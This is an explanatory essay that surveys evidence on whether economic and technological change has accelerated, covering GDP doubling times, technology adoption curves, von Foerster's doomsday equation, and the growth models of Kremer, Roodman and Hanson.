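# Has the pace of economic and technological change accelerated? The evidence from GDP doubling times and technology adoption speeds

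## What it means for change to speed up

People have argued for more than a century that economic and technological change is speeding up. In 1910 the architect Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London that development had sped up immensely within fifty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Some economists think roughly the opposite, that the world has used up the easy advances and new breakthroughs will take much more work.

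Most of the argument rests on data about how long economies of different eras took to double their output and how many years the telephone, radio, television, the internet and the mobile phone took to spread. Other measures exist, but *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, an essay from the Washington think tank ITIF, shows how little of the economy each one covers. Energy use does not reflect efficiency, so by that measure a driver is more advanced than a passenger on a high-speed train. Patents range from the microchip to inventions with no effect. Computing power matters much more for information technology than for cars. ITIF also found that the measures conflicted, with computing power growing exponentially, patent counts rising far more slowly, and economic growth weak.

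### Output and its growth rate

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians count only final goods and services to avoid counting anything twice. They count bread but not the flour in it, for example, because the price of the bread already includes the flour's value. The official American definition, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, is the value of what industry and government produce minus the goods and services they use up. Callen, in *Gross Domestic Product*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, points out that GDP excludes unpaid work, so a baker adds to it by selling a loaf but not by making the same loaf for his family.

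Economists correct GDP for inflation before comparing years, because otherwise a country that produced the same goods at twice the price would seem to have doubled its output. Gross world product (GWP) is GDP for the whole world. It was about $180 trillion in 2025, in dollars adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. Nobody kept such accounts in ancient times, so researchers infer ancient output mostly from population estimates.

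The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. Someone who says the economy is "moving faster" may mean that the yearly gains are larger, that the growth rate is high, or that the growth rate is rising, which is the only one of the three that is acceleration.

Larger gains in output don't by themselves show that the growth rate has risen. In an example from MeasuringWorth, a website on historical economic data, an economy of 100 that adds 2 and an economy of 1,000 that adds 20 both grow by 2%. The gain can even rise while the rate falls. World output grew by about $5.2 trillion (3.8%) in 2017 and about $5.9 trillion (3.4%) in 2025.

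A high growth rate isn't acceleration either. China's GDP per person grew by an average of 4.5% a year between 1960 and 2010, according to CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Uneven development on a global scale*, a chapter of a free economics textbook. That is very fast growth over half a century, but a country that grew by exactly 4.5% every year would be growing no faster at the end of the period than at the start.

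The word "exponential" makes the confusion worse. In everyday speech it means "extremely fast", but in mathematics it means growth at a constant percentage rate, whether fast or slow. A savings account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially. In the strict sense, then, technology that improves exponentially is not accelerating.

### Doubling times

Growth rates over human history span five orders of magnitude, according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*. Tiny percentages are hard to compare intuitively, so long-run studies usually convert growth rates into doubling times, the number of years a quantity would take to double at its current growth rate.

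The formula takes two steps. If output grows at a rate g, written as a fraction (3% is 0.03), each year multiplies it by 1 + g, and T years multiply it by (1 + g)^T. Setting that product equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. For small rates, ln(1 + g) is almost equal to g, so dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives the approximate doubling time.

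| Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years, by the formula | By the rule of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 867 | 875 |
| 1% | 69.7 | 70 |
| 2% | 35.0 | 35 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 23.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 7 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The shortcut is accurate enough at the rates at which whole economies grow, but at very high rates it gives doubling times that are too short. The top row of the table is close to growth in the farming era, for which the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, estimated a doubling time of 860 or 909 years, depending on the version of his model. More recently, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year.

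An average growth rate doesn't show whether growth sped up. China's average of 4.5% implies that income per person doubled every 15 or 16 years, but CORE Econ notes that it took 22 years to double after 1960 and then about 13 years to double again.

Successive doubling times are a useful test of whether growth is speeding up. Suppose a population of 100 million in the year 1 doubles every 1,000 years. It reaches 200 million around the year 1000, 400 million around 2000, and 1.6 billion only around 4000. This is exponential growth, because the doubling times are equal. In an example from Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a blog essay on long-run growth, each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (1,000 years, then 500, 250 and 125), and the population reaches 1.6 billion by 1875. The sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 and so on never exceeds 2,000, so infinitely many doublings fit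 in before the year 2001.

Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The equation for such growth reaches infinity at a finite date, called the singularity, but no real population or economy can grow to infinity.

The researcher Paul Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong to give the doubling times for world output since the year 0 as 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, with the last doubling ending in 1995. The doubling times shrink enormously and then stop shrinking. Christiano used a version of DeLong's figures that leaves out an allowance for new kinds of goods, and in that version the doubling that began in 1995 was still unfinished when he wrote, more than 20 years later. Roodman's figures show somewhat faster recent growth, with a doubling in the 19 years to 2019.

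### Reading a logarithmic scale

On an ordinary chart, each step up the vertical axis adds the same amount. On a logarithmic scale each step multiplies by the same factor, so that $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion sit at equal distances from one another. Equal distances then stand for equal percentage changes, and the slope of the line shows the growth rate. A straight line means a constant rate, and a steeper straight line means a higher constant rate. Acceleration appears as a line that bends upward. (On an ordinary chart constant growth bends upward too, and it is easy to mistake that bend for a speed-up.)

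CORE Econ plots the same incomes for South Korea, China and India on an ordinary chart and a logarithmic one. On the ordinary chart, the three countries seem to start at the same level in 1960, and South Korea then climbs steeply up to 2020. The logarithmic chart shows that South Korea was already about 30% richer than India in 1960, and that its growth slowed after about 2000, which the steep climb on the ordinary chart hides.

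Roodman plots world output since 10,000 BCE on a logarithmic scale. The best-fitting straight line fits the data poorly, so a constant growth rate is a bad description of the whole period. His next chart also compresses the time axis, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before a chosen date are equally far apart. On that chart, a straight line means hyperbolic growth, and a constant growth rate appears as a curve.

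### Total output and output per person

Output can grow because there are more people or because each person produces more. For small percentages, the growth rate of total output is roughly population growth plus growth in output per person. World output grew by about 3.4% a year between 2000 and 2025, and output per person by about 2.2%. Population growth accounts for the remaining 1.2 points or so.

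For most of history, nearly all economic growth was growth in population. In a Malthusian economy, named after Thomas Malthus, extra output leads to extra people, so income per person stays near subsistence. Roodman's series begins with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, and he notes that most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800. Total output could therefore accelerate for thousands of years while the typical farmer got no richer.

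The two measures can still lead to different conclusions today. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth in world output has accelerated significantly over the last 10,000 years, while GDP per person in frontier economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Frontier economies are countries that already use the most productive known techniques, so they cannot grow by copying others. Both findings can be true because whether growth has accelerated depends on what is measured, where, and since when.

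Growth in total output can also slow while output per person keeps growing at the same rate. As countries grow richer, death rates fall and then birth rates fall, which demographers call the demographic transition. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, by Roodman's figures, and had halved by the time he wrote. Suppose output per person grows by 2% a year throughout, while population growth drops from 2% to 1%. Growth in total output then drops from about 4% to about 3%, and the economy's doubling time lengthens from about 18 years to about 23, although living standards improve as fast as before. Roodman prefers total output for his purposes because he considers it a better guide to an economy's capacity for innovation than population alone. Output per person is the more natural measure of living standards.

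### Adoption times and the S-curve

The other body of data consists of adoption times for particular products. An adoption time is the number of years from a technology's start date until it reaches a stated share or number of users. Many familiar charts draw on compilations such as Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017), which covers 1860 to 2019. It combines more than a dozen sources, including a 1942 study of transport building, histories of household appliances, census data and Pew surveys.

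Adoption time is counted from a start date, and there is usually more than one candidate. Landlines took about a century to reach saturation in households, according to the World Economic Forum (2018), counting from the telephone's invention in 1876. *Chart of the Week*, a short Pew Research Center article (DeSilver, 2014), gives three possible start dates for the World Wide Web: Tim Berners-Lee sketched it in 1989, built it in late 1990, and opened it to the public in August 1991. A difference of two years matters much more for a technology that spread in ten years than for one that took a century.

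The gap is much wider for the video recorder. It was invented in 1952, but ownership rose sharply only in the late 1970s, according to Synthesis' *Diffusion of New Technologies* (2011). Counting from the invention adds about 25 years in which almost nobody owned one.

Once a product starts to spread, its adoption usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off when nearly everyone has it. The Cistercian monasteries of medieval Europe also spread this way. One common explanation is that people place different values on a new product. A few buy it at almost any price, most buy when it becomes cheap or good enough, and some hold out for years. Since few buyers soon give the product up, the total climbs steeply while the large middle group is buying and flattens when few people are left to buy. Another explanation is that people need time to learn about the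 product.

The flattening is unavoidable because a share cannot pass 100%. A product that 1% of households own can double its share only six times, to 64%, before another doubling would exceed 100%. GDP has no such ceiling, so on paper its growth rate can rise without limit, though a real economy would run into physical constraints. An adoption share can also fall. By 2025 mobile phones had reached 98% in the United States and landlines had dropped to 20% of households, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025*.

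The claim that adoption is accelerating means that later technologies move through their adoption curves in fewer years than earlier ones did. Adoption of every successful technology still slows towards the end of its own curve.

### Why the two kinds of data are separate evidence

GDP measures output across a whole economy. Adoption times measure how quickly selected products spread, so the results depend on which products are chosen. The two are related, since Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, writes that the contribution of new technologies to growth depends largely on how, and how fast, they spread. But they are not equivalent, and Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, treat the patterns of diffusion and its economic consequences as different questions.

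A product can reach nearly every household in a few years but add little to measured output, because it is cheap or replaces something people already paid for. It may also improve life in ways that prices reflect poorly; ITIF gives the mobile phone as an example. A poor country can grow very quickly by adopting techniques that are decades old elsewhere, so its growth is no measure of how fast the newest inventions spread. Either adoption or GDP growth could therefore speed up without the other.

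### Five views

Roodman and Christiano see one long acceleration, in which the world economy has on average grown faster as it has grown larger. Hanson sees a few long eras, each with a roughly constant growth rate, and rare jumps between them. According to Slate Star Codex, the acceleration was real but ended around 1960, when doubling times stopped shrinking. Kurzweil, whose data DeSilver presents, holds that new technologies are reaching the public faster and faster. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, and Theodore Modis, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), suggest that great events may only seem to cluster near the present because people remember the recent past in more detail.

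## The case that growth has accelerated continuously

Roodman estimates that the world economy produced about $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars. In 2019 it produced $73.6 trillion. People who think growth has accelerated continuously attribute the acceleration to a feedback loop in which a larger economy produces more new ideas, and those ideas make it grow faster. On this view, the farming and industrial revolutions were parts of the same acceleration, and neither needs a special explanation.

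The claim that growth has accelerated continuously is stronger than the claim that it is faster than it used to be, because it means that one equation relates the growth rate to the size of the economy across 12,000 years. The first well-known version of the equation described population instead of output.

### The doomsday equation

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, Mora and Amiot, published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science* on November 4, 1960. Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their numbers level off. *Doomsday* argued that people are different because they can communicate. People who form coalitions are in effect a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition plays better. So the paper assumed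 that the growth rate of a human population rises with its size.

To test this they searched the literature for estimates of world population, and threw out those that seemed to be copies of one another. That left 24, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The curve that fitted them best was:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The population estimates were typically within about 7% of the curve. The annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, which gives 0.05% in the year 1 and 1.5% in 1960. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time.

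| Year | Years left | Population by the equation | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,026 | 95 million | 1,020 years |
| 1000 | 1,027 | 187 million | 517 years |
| 1500 | 527 | 362 million | 265 years |
| 1800 | 227 | 833 million | 114 years |
| 1900 | 127 | 1.5 billion | 64 years |
| 1960 | 67 | 2.8 billion | 34 years |
| 1994 | 33 | 5.6 billion | 17 years |
| 2020 | 7 | 26.6 billion | 3.5 years |

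Von Foerster and colleagues also extended the curve back in time. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a lone "Adam" 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. They added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years from the population evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. They did not publish these calculations, but if they were right, the curve had been stable for a millennium.

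The date had a stated margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so the singularity could fall anywhere between the middle of 2021 and the spring of 2032. According to a *Science* news report reposted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), the New York Times reported that von Foerster looked for a suitable day near the centre of that range and found Friday the 13th of November 2026. November 13 was also his birthday. Roodman suspects that the authors chose the date first and fitted the rest of the equation to it. The figure 2026.87 does correspond to the middle of November, which would be an unlikely coincidence for an estimate with an eleven-year range.

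### How long population followed the curve

Demographers criticized the paper, pointing out that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes. But the doubling time on the paper's curve doesn't drop below nine months until 2025, so the objection has little bearing on the decades before. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time.

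Dorn was wrong about the speed. The bibliography in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 article in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" and one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". There were still slightly more people than the equation gave as late as 1994, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* In an interview for Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern puts the start of the failure at around 1993, halfway between publication and doomsday. The gap then widened quickly because the curve was already close to vertical. The world had about 8.3 billion people in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), but the equation had passed three times that number by 2020. The margin of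 error formally runs until 2032, but the forecast can no longer come true.

The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna planned a two-day conference around the doomsday date, on the sense and nonsense of end-of-the-world predictions. In *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall called the equation's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha (2026) replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that Birchenall had missed the irony, since von Foerster plainly did not expect doomsday in 2026.

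The 1960 text supports Rocha. It ends with a call for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population steady, which would have meant reducing the average number of children per family to a little over two. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave out that choice, even though the text recommended it. Birth rates then fell in most of the world during the demographic transition, without a peoplo-stat.

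Birchenall's warning applies to extrapolating the curve, not to the 2,000 years of data it had already fitted. A defender of continuous acceleration can reply that the feedback was real for as long as extra output led to a larger population. To be convincing, that reply needs a mechanism, which von Foerster and colleagues had only sketched.

### Kremer's mechanism

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee, offered an explanation for accelerating growth. His argument rests on three assumptions, and the algebra is short if each is put in its simplest form.

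Start with production. Output Y depends on technology A and on population P, while the amount of land stays the same:

Y = A · P^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 because each additional worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Better technology raises the output of any given number of workers.

The next assumption, from Malthus, is that population grows until income per person is back at a subsistence level m. Then Y/P = m, and substituting the production equation gives P^(1−α) = A/m, so technology alone determines how many people the land can support. If α is one half, a 10% improvement in technology supports 21% more people (1.1 squared), each as poor as before. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

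The last assumption is that technology comes from useful ideas, that each person has the same small chance of having one, and that everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Roodman borrows Thomas Jefferson's comparison with a candle, which can light another without losing its own flame. Under this assumption, a population twice as large has twice as many ideas, and each idea makes everyone more productive, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, or c · P for some constant c.

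Putting the pieces together, the growth rate of population is c · P/(1−α). Multiplying by P turns the growth rate into the yearly increase:

dP/dt = a · P^2, with a = c/(1−α)

Output is just m times population, so it follows a law of the same form. This is almost exactly von Foerster's equation.

The exponent need not be 2. Early inventions may be easier than later ones, in which case a society with advanced technology needs more people to achieve the same percentage improvement. If the difficulty rises as A^θ, the growth rate of technology is c · P/A^θ. Since A itself rises with P^(1−α), the growth rate of population ends up proportional to P^B, where B = 1 − θ(1−α). The general law, written for any quantity y, is:

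dy/dt = a · y^(1+B)

B measures how strongly growth responds to size. Growth is exponential when B is 0 and hyperbolic at any B above 0, so ideas can get harder to find without ending the acceleration. When α is one half, B stays positive as long as θ is below 2.

Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years and used them to estimate B. According to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Kremer's data up to 1960, just before world fertility began to fall, gave a B of 1.22, with a standard error of about 0.11. If population had grown exponentially, B would have been near zero.

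### How fast the doublings shrink

The law fixes the length of every doubling. Under it, the time y needs to go from y0 to 2·y0 is:

T = (1 − 2^(−B)) / (a · B · y0^B)

Starting from 2·y0 instead only makes the denominator 2^B times as large, so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before it. For B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Whenever 2^(−B) is below 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, equal to the first doubling time divided by 1 − 2^(−B), and the singularity comes at the end of that time.

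| B | Each doubling time as a share of the last | Rise in the growth rate when the economy doubles | Total of all doublings if the first takes 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none | no limit |
| 0.55 | 68% | 46% | 3,155 years |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 2,000 years |
| 1.22 | 43% | 133% | 1,752 years |

The second row uses Roodman's estimate for world output, under which a thousand-year doubling is followed by doublings of 683, 467, 319 and 218 years. This speed-up is gentler than von Foerster's, but the doubling times still shrink to zero by a finite date. If the series starts from the actual doubling between 2000 and 2019, the next three doublings would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and the doubling time would reach zero around 2060.

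### Growth without more people

Kremer's mechanism stopped describing the modern world when higher incomes no longer led families to have more children, but output kept growing. To extend the argument beyond that point, its defenders need another way for output to speed up its own growth, and the obvious candidate is investment.

Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three is like building a second copy of the economy, which doubles output. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. By the same arithmetic, the next generation multiplies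 output by 49. Growth accelerates even though the share of output invested in each input stays the same.

Standard growth theory avoids this result by assumption. The economist Robert Solow's 1950s model assumes that technology improves at a constant rate that nothing inside the economy affects, so the economy settles down to constant growth. Solow knew what the alternative looked like, and joked that it was one thing to say that a quantity would eventually exceed any bound and quite another to say that it would do so before Christmas.

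Roodman's reply is the best argument on this side of the debate. Richer societies spend more on research, so a theory of the very long run should let output affect technology. He finds that constant growth almost never occurs in a theory that does this. The steady growth of rich countries then needs explaining. In the United States, for example, income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. The economist Charles Jones has proposed steady population growth as the underlying cause, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income growth hardly changed.

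Growth can accelerate even as research becomes less productive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found such a decline in research productivity, which looks like a serious objection to accelerating growth. Roodman put their American data into his illustrative model and found that a standstill was still unstable. Research would have to get harder about three times as steeply as their figures suggest for a standstill to become stable. The result is weaker evidence that growth will accelerate, because it depends on the simple production formula he chose.

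### Putting chance into the model

A smooth curve is an odd way to describe a history that includes the fall of Rome and the Black Death. Earlier researchers mostly fitted a curve and treated the gaps between it and the data as errors, which would be reasonable if the effects of every shock faded by the next observation. But when an economy's growth depends on its size, shocks have lasting effects. A plague leaves fewer people to have ideas, which slows growth afterwards and shifts the economy's whole later path.

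Roodman therefore built the shocks into the growth process itself, with mathematics that economists use to price stock options:

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is gross world product. The first term in the bracket is the feedback from the previous equations. The second covers steady losses such as depreciation, for which δ is negative. The last part adds chance, where dW is a tiny random step up or down and σ sets the size of the steps. Roodman chose this form for the random part because it keeps the equation solvable, and he concedes that it may misrepresent how random history was.

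Roodman also chose this approach because his data are unevenly spaced. The first two observations in his series are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. His equation applies to gaps of any length, while Kremer's method is inconsistent when the gaps vary. When Roodman tested both on simulated histories in which he knew the true value of B, his own estimates had a spread of 0.05 and those from Kremer's method had a spread of 0.136.

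His preferred version starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one observation per decade after 1950. It gives a B of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which puts the estimate 11 standard errors above zero. Among simulated histories that start from the same $1.6 billion, one reaches its singularity by 3000 BCE and others have not reached theirs by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. This is a close match, but a model fitted to the same numbers should match them fairly closely.

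Roodman had hoped that adding chance to his model would make infinite output merely possible. Starting from output in 2019, however, the median year of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct, which is what nearly all of the doubt is about, so it should not be read as a probability about the real world.

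The date moves with the choice of data, though less than one might expect. Adding estimates back to a million BCE gives 2041, or 2060 if the series also includes every year since 1950. When Roodman scaled the ancient figures down or up by as much as a factor of 2.7, the median moved only to 2050 or 2043. (The early figures are rough all the same, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel disputes that they can show a continuous acceleration at all.)

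The choice of measure matters much more. For population alone, the median explosion comes in 2175. For income per person, the model is close to useless, because its median simulated history has exploded by 6600 BCE. Income barely moved for millennia and then shot up within a few centuries, and an equation with a single variable cannot reproduce both. So the evidence for continuous acceleration applies only to total output.

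### Where the curve misses

In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to data before a given date and compared its forecast with what came next. Using observations up to 1700, he simulated many paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in about 95% of them. When he added the 1820 figure and forecast 1870, output was again above the 90th percentile, and the same happened in 1913. From 1990 onwards, output was lower than forecast four times in a row.

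If the model were right, the results would scatter evenly between 0 and 100%, with no pattern from one to the next. Instead, three very high results are followed by a run of low ones. This suggests that the nineteenth century broke with earlier history, and that growth since the late twentieth century has been slower and steadier than continuous acceleration implies. Roodman accepts both points, the first of which supports Hanson's rival account.

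The Australian researcher Ron Nielsen takes the opposite position on the nineteenth century. He claims that a single hyperbola fits world GDP until about 1955 and that no industrial take-off ever occurred. He says people see a take-off because a hyperbola looks flat for a long time and then steep, although nothing special happens at the bend. He is right about how hyperbolas look, but a curve can pass close to the data even when there is a break in the trend. On Roodman's chart, which compresses both axes, the industrial revolution is only a ripple along the line, yet forecasts from earlier data were too low three times in a row. Forecasting is a more demanding test than closeness of fit, and these results are hard to reconcile with Nielsen's claim.

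Since Roodman wrote, growth has been slower than the model would suggest. If output had followed a smooth curve with a B of 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, it would have grown by about three quarters between 2017 and 2025, and the growth rate in 2025 would have been about 8%. Output actually grew by roughly a quarter, and the rate in 2025 was 3.4%. A random model allows for slow spells, so eight years cannot refute it, but growth had already been falling short for decades.

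### Why Roodman does not expect infinity

Roodman takes the conventional forecast seriously too. Population growth should slow or stop by 2100 and poorer countries will run out of techniques to copy, so world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. He offers his model as a check on that forecast, not a replacement for it. He points out that when an equation in physics runs to infinity, someone has usually applied it beyond the conditions where it holds, and something it leaves out has started to matter.

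Roodman's equation assumes that innovation happens in infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly. Real inventions come in discrete steps and take time to spread, which is enough to keep output from becoming literally infinite. Output could still become enormous, and he considers artificial intelligence the most plausible route to that, since machines that could plan and act as well as people would open up new kinds of production.

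The equation also leaves out how people would react. It holds the investment rate constant, but people would save, spend and regulate differently in an economy that doubled every year.

Production needs energy and materials, and the flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior is limited. Roodman added to a simulated economy a stock of natural resources that sunlight slowly renewed and production used up. The extra resources made the explosion start about a thousand years earlier, but it then consumed the stock so quickly that output collapsed towards zero.

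## The case that growth jumped a few times

Roodman's forecasts for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all too low, which is roughly what one would expect if something new had started, as Hanson thinks it had. He calls each of his long eras of steady growth a growth mode. Farming economies grew more than a hundred times as fast as hunting ones, and by his preferred estimate industrial economies grow faster than farming ones by a similar factor. Other writers had described growth this way for decades, but Hanson knew of nobody who had formally fitted the description to data.

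### Adding up exponentials

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output between two million BCE and 2000, mostly DeLong's, and measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence. His first and simplest model treated output as the sum of several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. A quantity that starts tiny but grows quickly makes no visible difference to the total for a long time, and later makes up nearly all of it. A sum of three quantities fitted the data badly, so he used four.

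| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed relative to the previous mode | Doublings of output it brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 150 times | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 270 times | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times | more than 6.3 |

For the growth mode before hunting, Hanson uses the growth of animal brains. After animals appeared in the fossil record about 550 million years ago, the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. He includes this as a reference point and admits that it is not obviously growth in output.

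The 58-year mode is harder to interpret. Hanson thinks the fit includes it only to smooth the change from farming to industry, which a plain sum would otherwise make too abrupt.

### Modes that compete and modes that help each other

His preferred version drops the extra term and changes how the modes combine. It uses a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

Output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

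Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and the power a describes how they interact. When a is 1, the formula is the sum of the two. When a is very large, output is the larger of the two, and the switch between them is instant.

If both modes have a size of 1, a plain sum gives 2. With a power of 2.4, the total is only 1.3, because the modes compete for the same resources. With a power of 0.094, the total is about 1,600, because each mode makes the other far more productive.

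The power also controls the speed of the transition. The growth rate of total output is an average of the two modes' growth rates, g_x and g_y, with x^a and y^a as the weights:

g = (x^a · g_x + y^a · g_y) / (x^a + y^a)

If the new mode is 100 times as large as the old one, it has 99% of the weight in a plain sum. It has almost all of the weight when the power a is 2.4, but only 61% when a is 0.094. With a low power, the old mode therefore slows growth long after the new one has overtaken it.

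| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed relative to the previous mode | Doublings of output it brought | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 160 times | 8.9 | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 240 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 150 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

By these numbers, farming's weight rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or around 1% of the time a hunting economy took to double. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to make the same rise, from roughly 1806 to 2234, which is nearly half the doubling time of a farming economy. So industry's transition takes fewer years, but farming's was more sudden relative to the extremely slow growth of the economy it replaced.

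The powers make some historical sense. Farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques improved farming. But the date of 2020 is awkward because, as Hanson notes, it means counting much of the modern non-farming economy as part of the "old" mode, so the labels "farming" and "industry" can't be taken literally.

### How much the good fit proves

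The average error was 1.8% for the plain sum and 1.7% for the preferred version. The best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10%.

Part of that advantage comes from flexibility. Each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola like von Foerster's has three. An equation with more adjustable numbers will usually fit the data more closely, even when the simpler one is true. Five extra numbers could hardly explain a gap this large if the errors were independent, but they aren't. Hanson found that the main errors in his fit were fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. A plague, for example, can shift growth for centuries, and a flexible curve can fit such fluctuations as well as the underlying trend.

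Christiano tried something similar on simulated histories in which growth accelerated continuously, with random shocks. In his comments on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he reports that two exponentials joined together often fitted these histories well, although the simulations contained no breaks. Roodman argues in the same discussion that any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits the data if a researcher may call every gap between them an error. He says the errors should look random, and that Hanson's paper, like most of this literature, never tests this systematically.

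In one good test, Hanson refit both versions using only data up to 1900 and forecast the next century. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. This is impressive, but the new mode was already under way by 1900, so it tested whether the model could forecast that mode's continuation, not its arrival. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry around 2060 instead of 2020.

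The preferred version also fits the years since 2000 poorly. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never approached. Hanson explained the difference by saying that the world was in the middle of a long, slow transition. But the fitted numbers imply that during this transition output should have nearly tripled between 2000 and 2020, with growth at 5.7% a year by the end and still rising. Output only roughly doubled. Part of the gap may come from the data, since Hanson used the version of DeLong's series that includes the allowance for new kinds of goods.

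### Why growth would jump

In Hanson's explanation, parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but nearly all of them slow down as the size of the total economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so thoroughly that it keeps growing at its own pace as it takes over, and the whole economy speeds up to match.

An economy's growth rate can rise sharply even if each of its sectors grows at a constant rate. For example, an economy might double every 900 years except for a new sector that makes up 0.1% of it and doubles every 15 years. Total growth starts at 0.08% a year. After 60 years, the new sector is still only 1.5% of the economy and total growth is 0.15%, a change that nobody would notice without modern statistics. After 150 years, the sector is almost half of the economy and growth is 2.3%. After 210 years, growth is 4.4%, more than fifty times the starting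 rate.

Hanson looked for traces of such hidden growth. Populations that lived on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming became dominant. For industry, he proposes science as the hidden growth. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. He concludes, "only weakly", that the new mode may consist of specialists spreading knowledge through their own networks. The evidence is weak because a researcher looking for something that doubles every 6 to 15 years has many series to choose from.

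This does not explain why the faster mode did not start earlier. It may require an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may be more likely to discover a new mode because it makes more attempts. Both explanations make growth depend on size, as the continuous account does, but the growth rate jumps when a new mode starts instead of rising gradually as the economy expands.

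Hanson's equations can describe the growth modes once they exist, but they don't explain how a mode begins. Roodman objects that, taken literally, they imply that the seeds of every economic revolution were already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and just took different lengths of time to grow large enough to notice. An industrial sector that had always doubled every 15 years would have doubled more than 130,000 times since then, so it would have started out far smaller than an atom.

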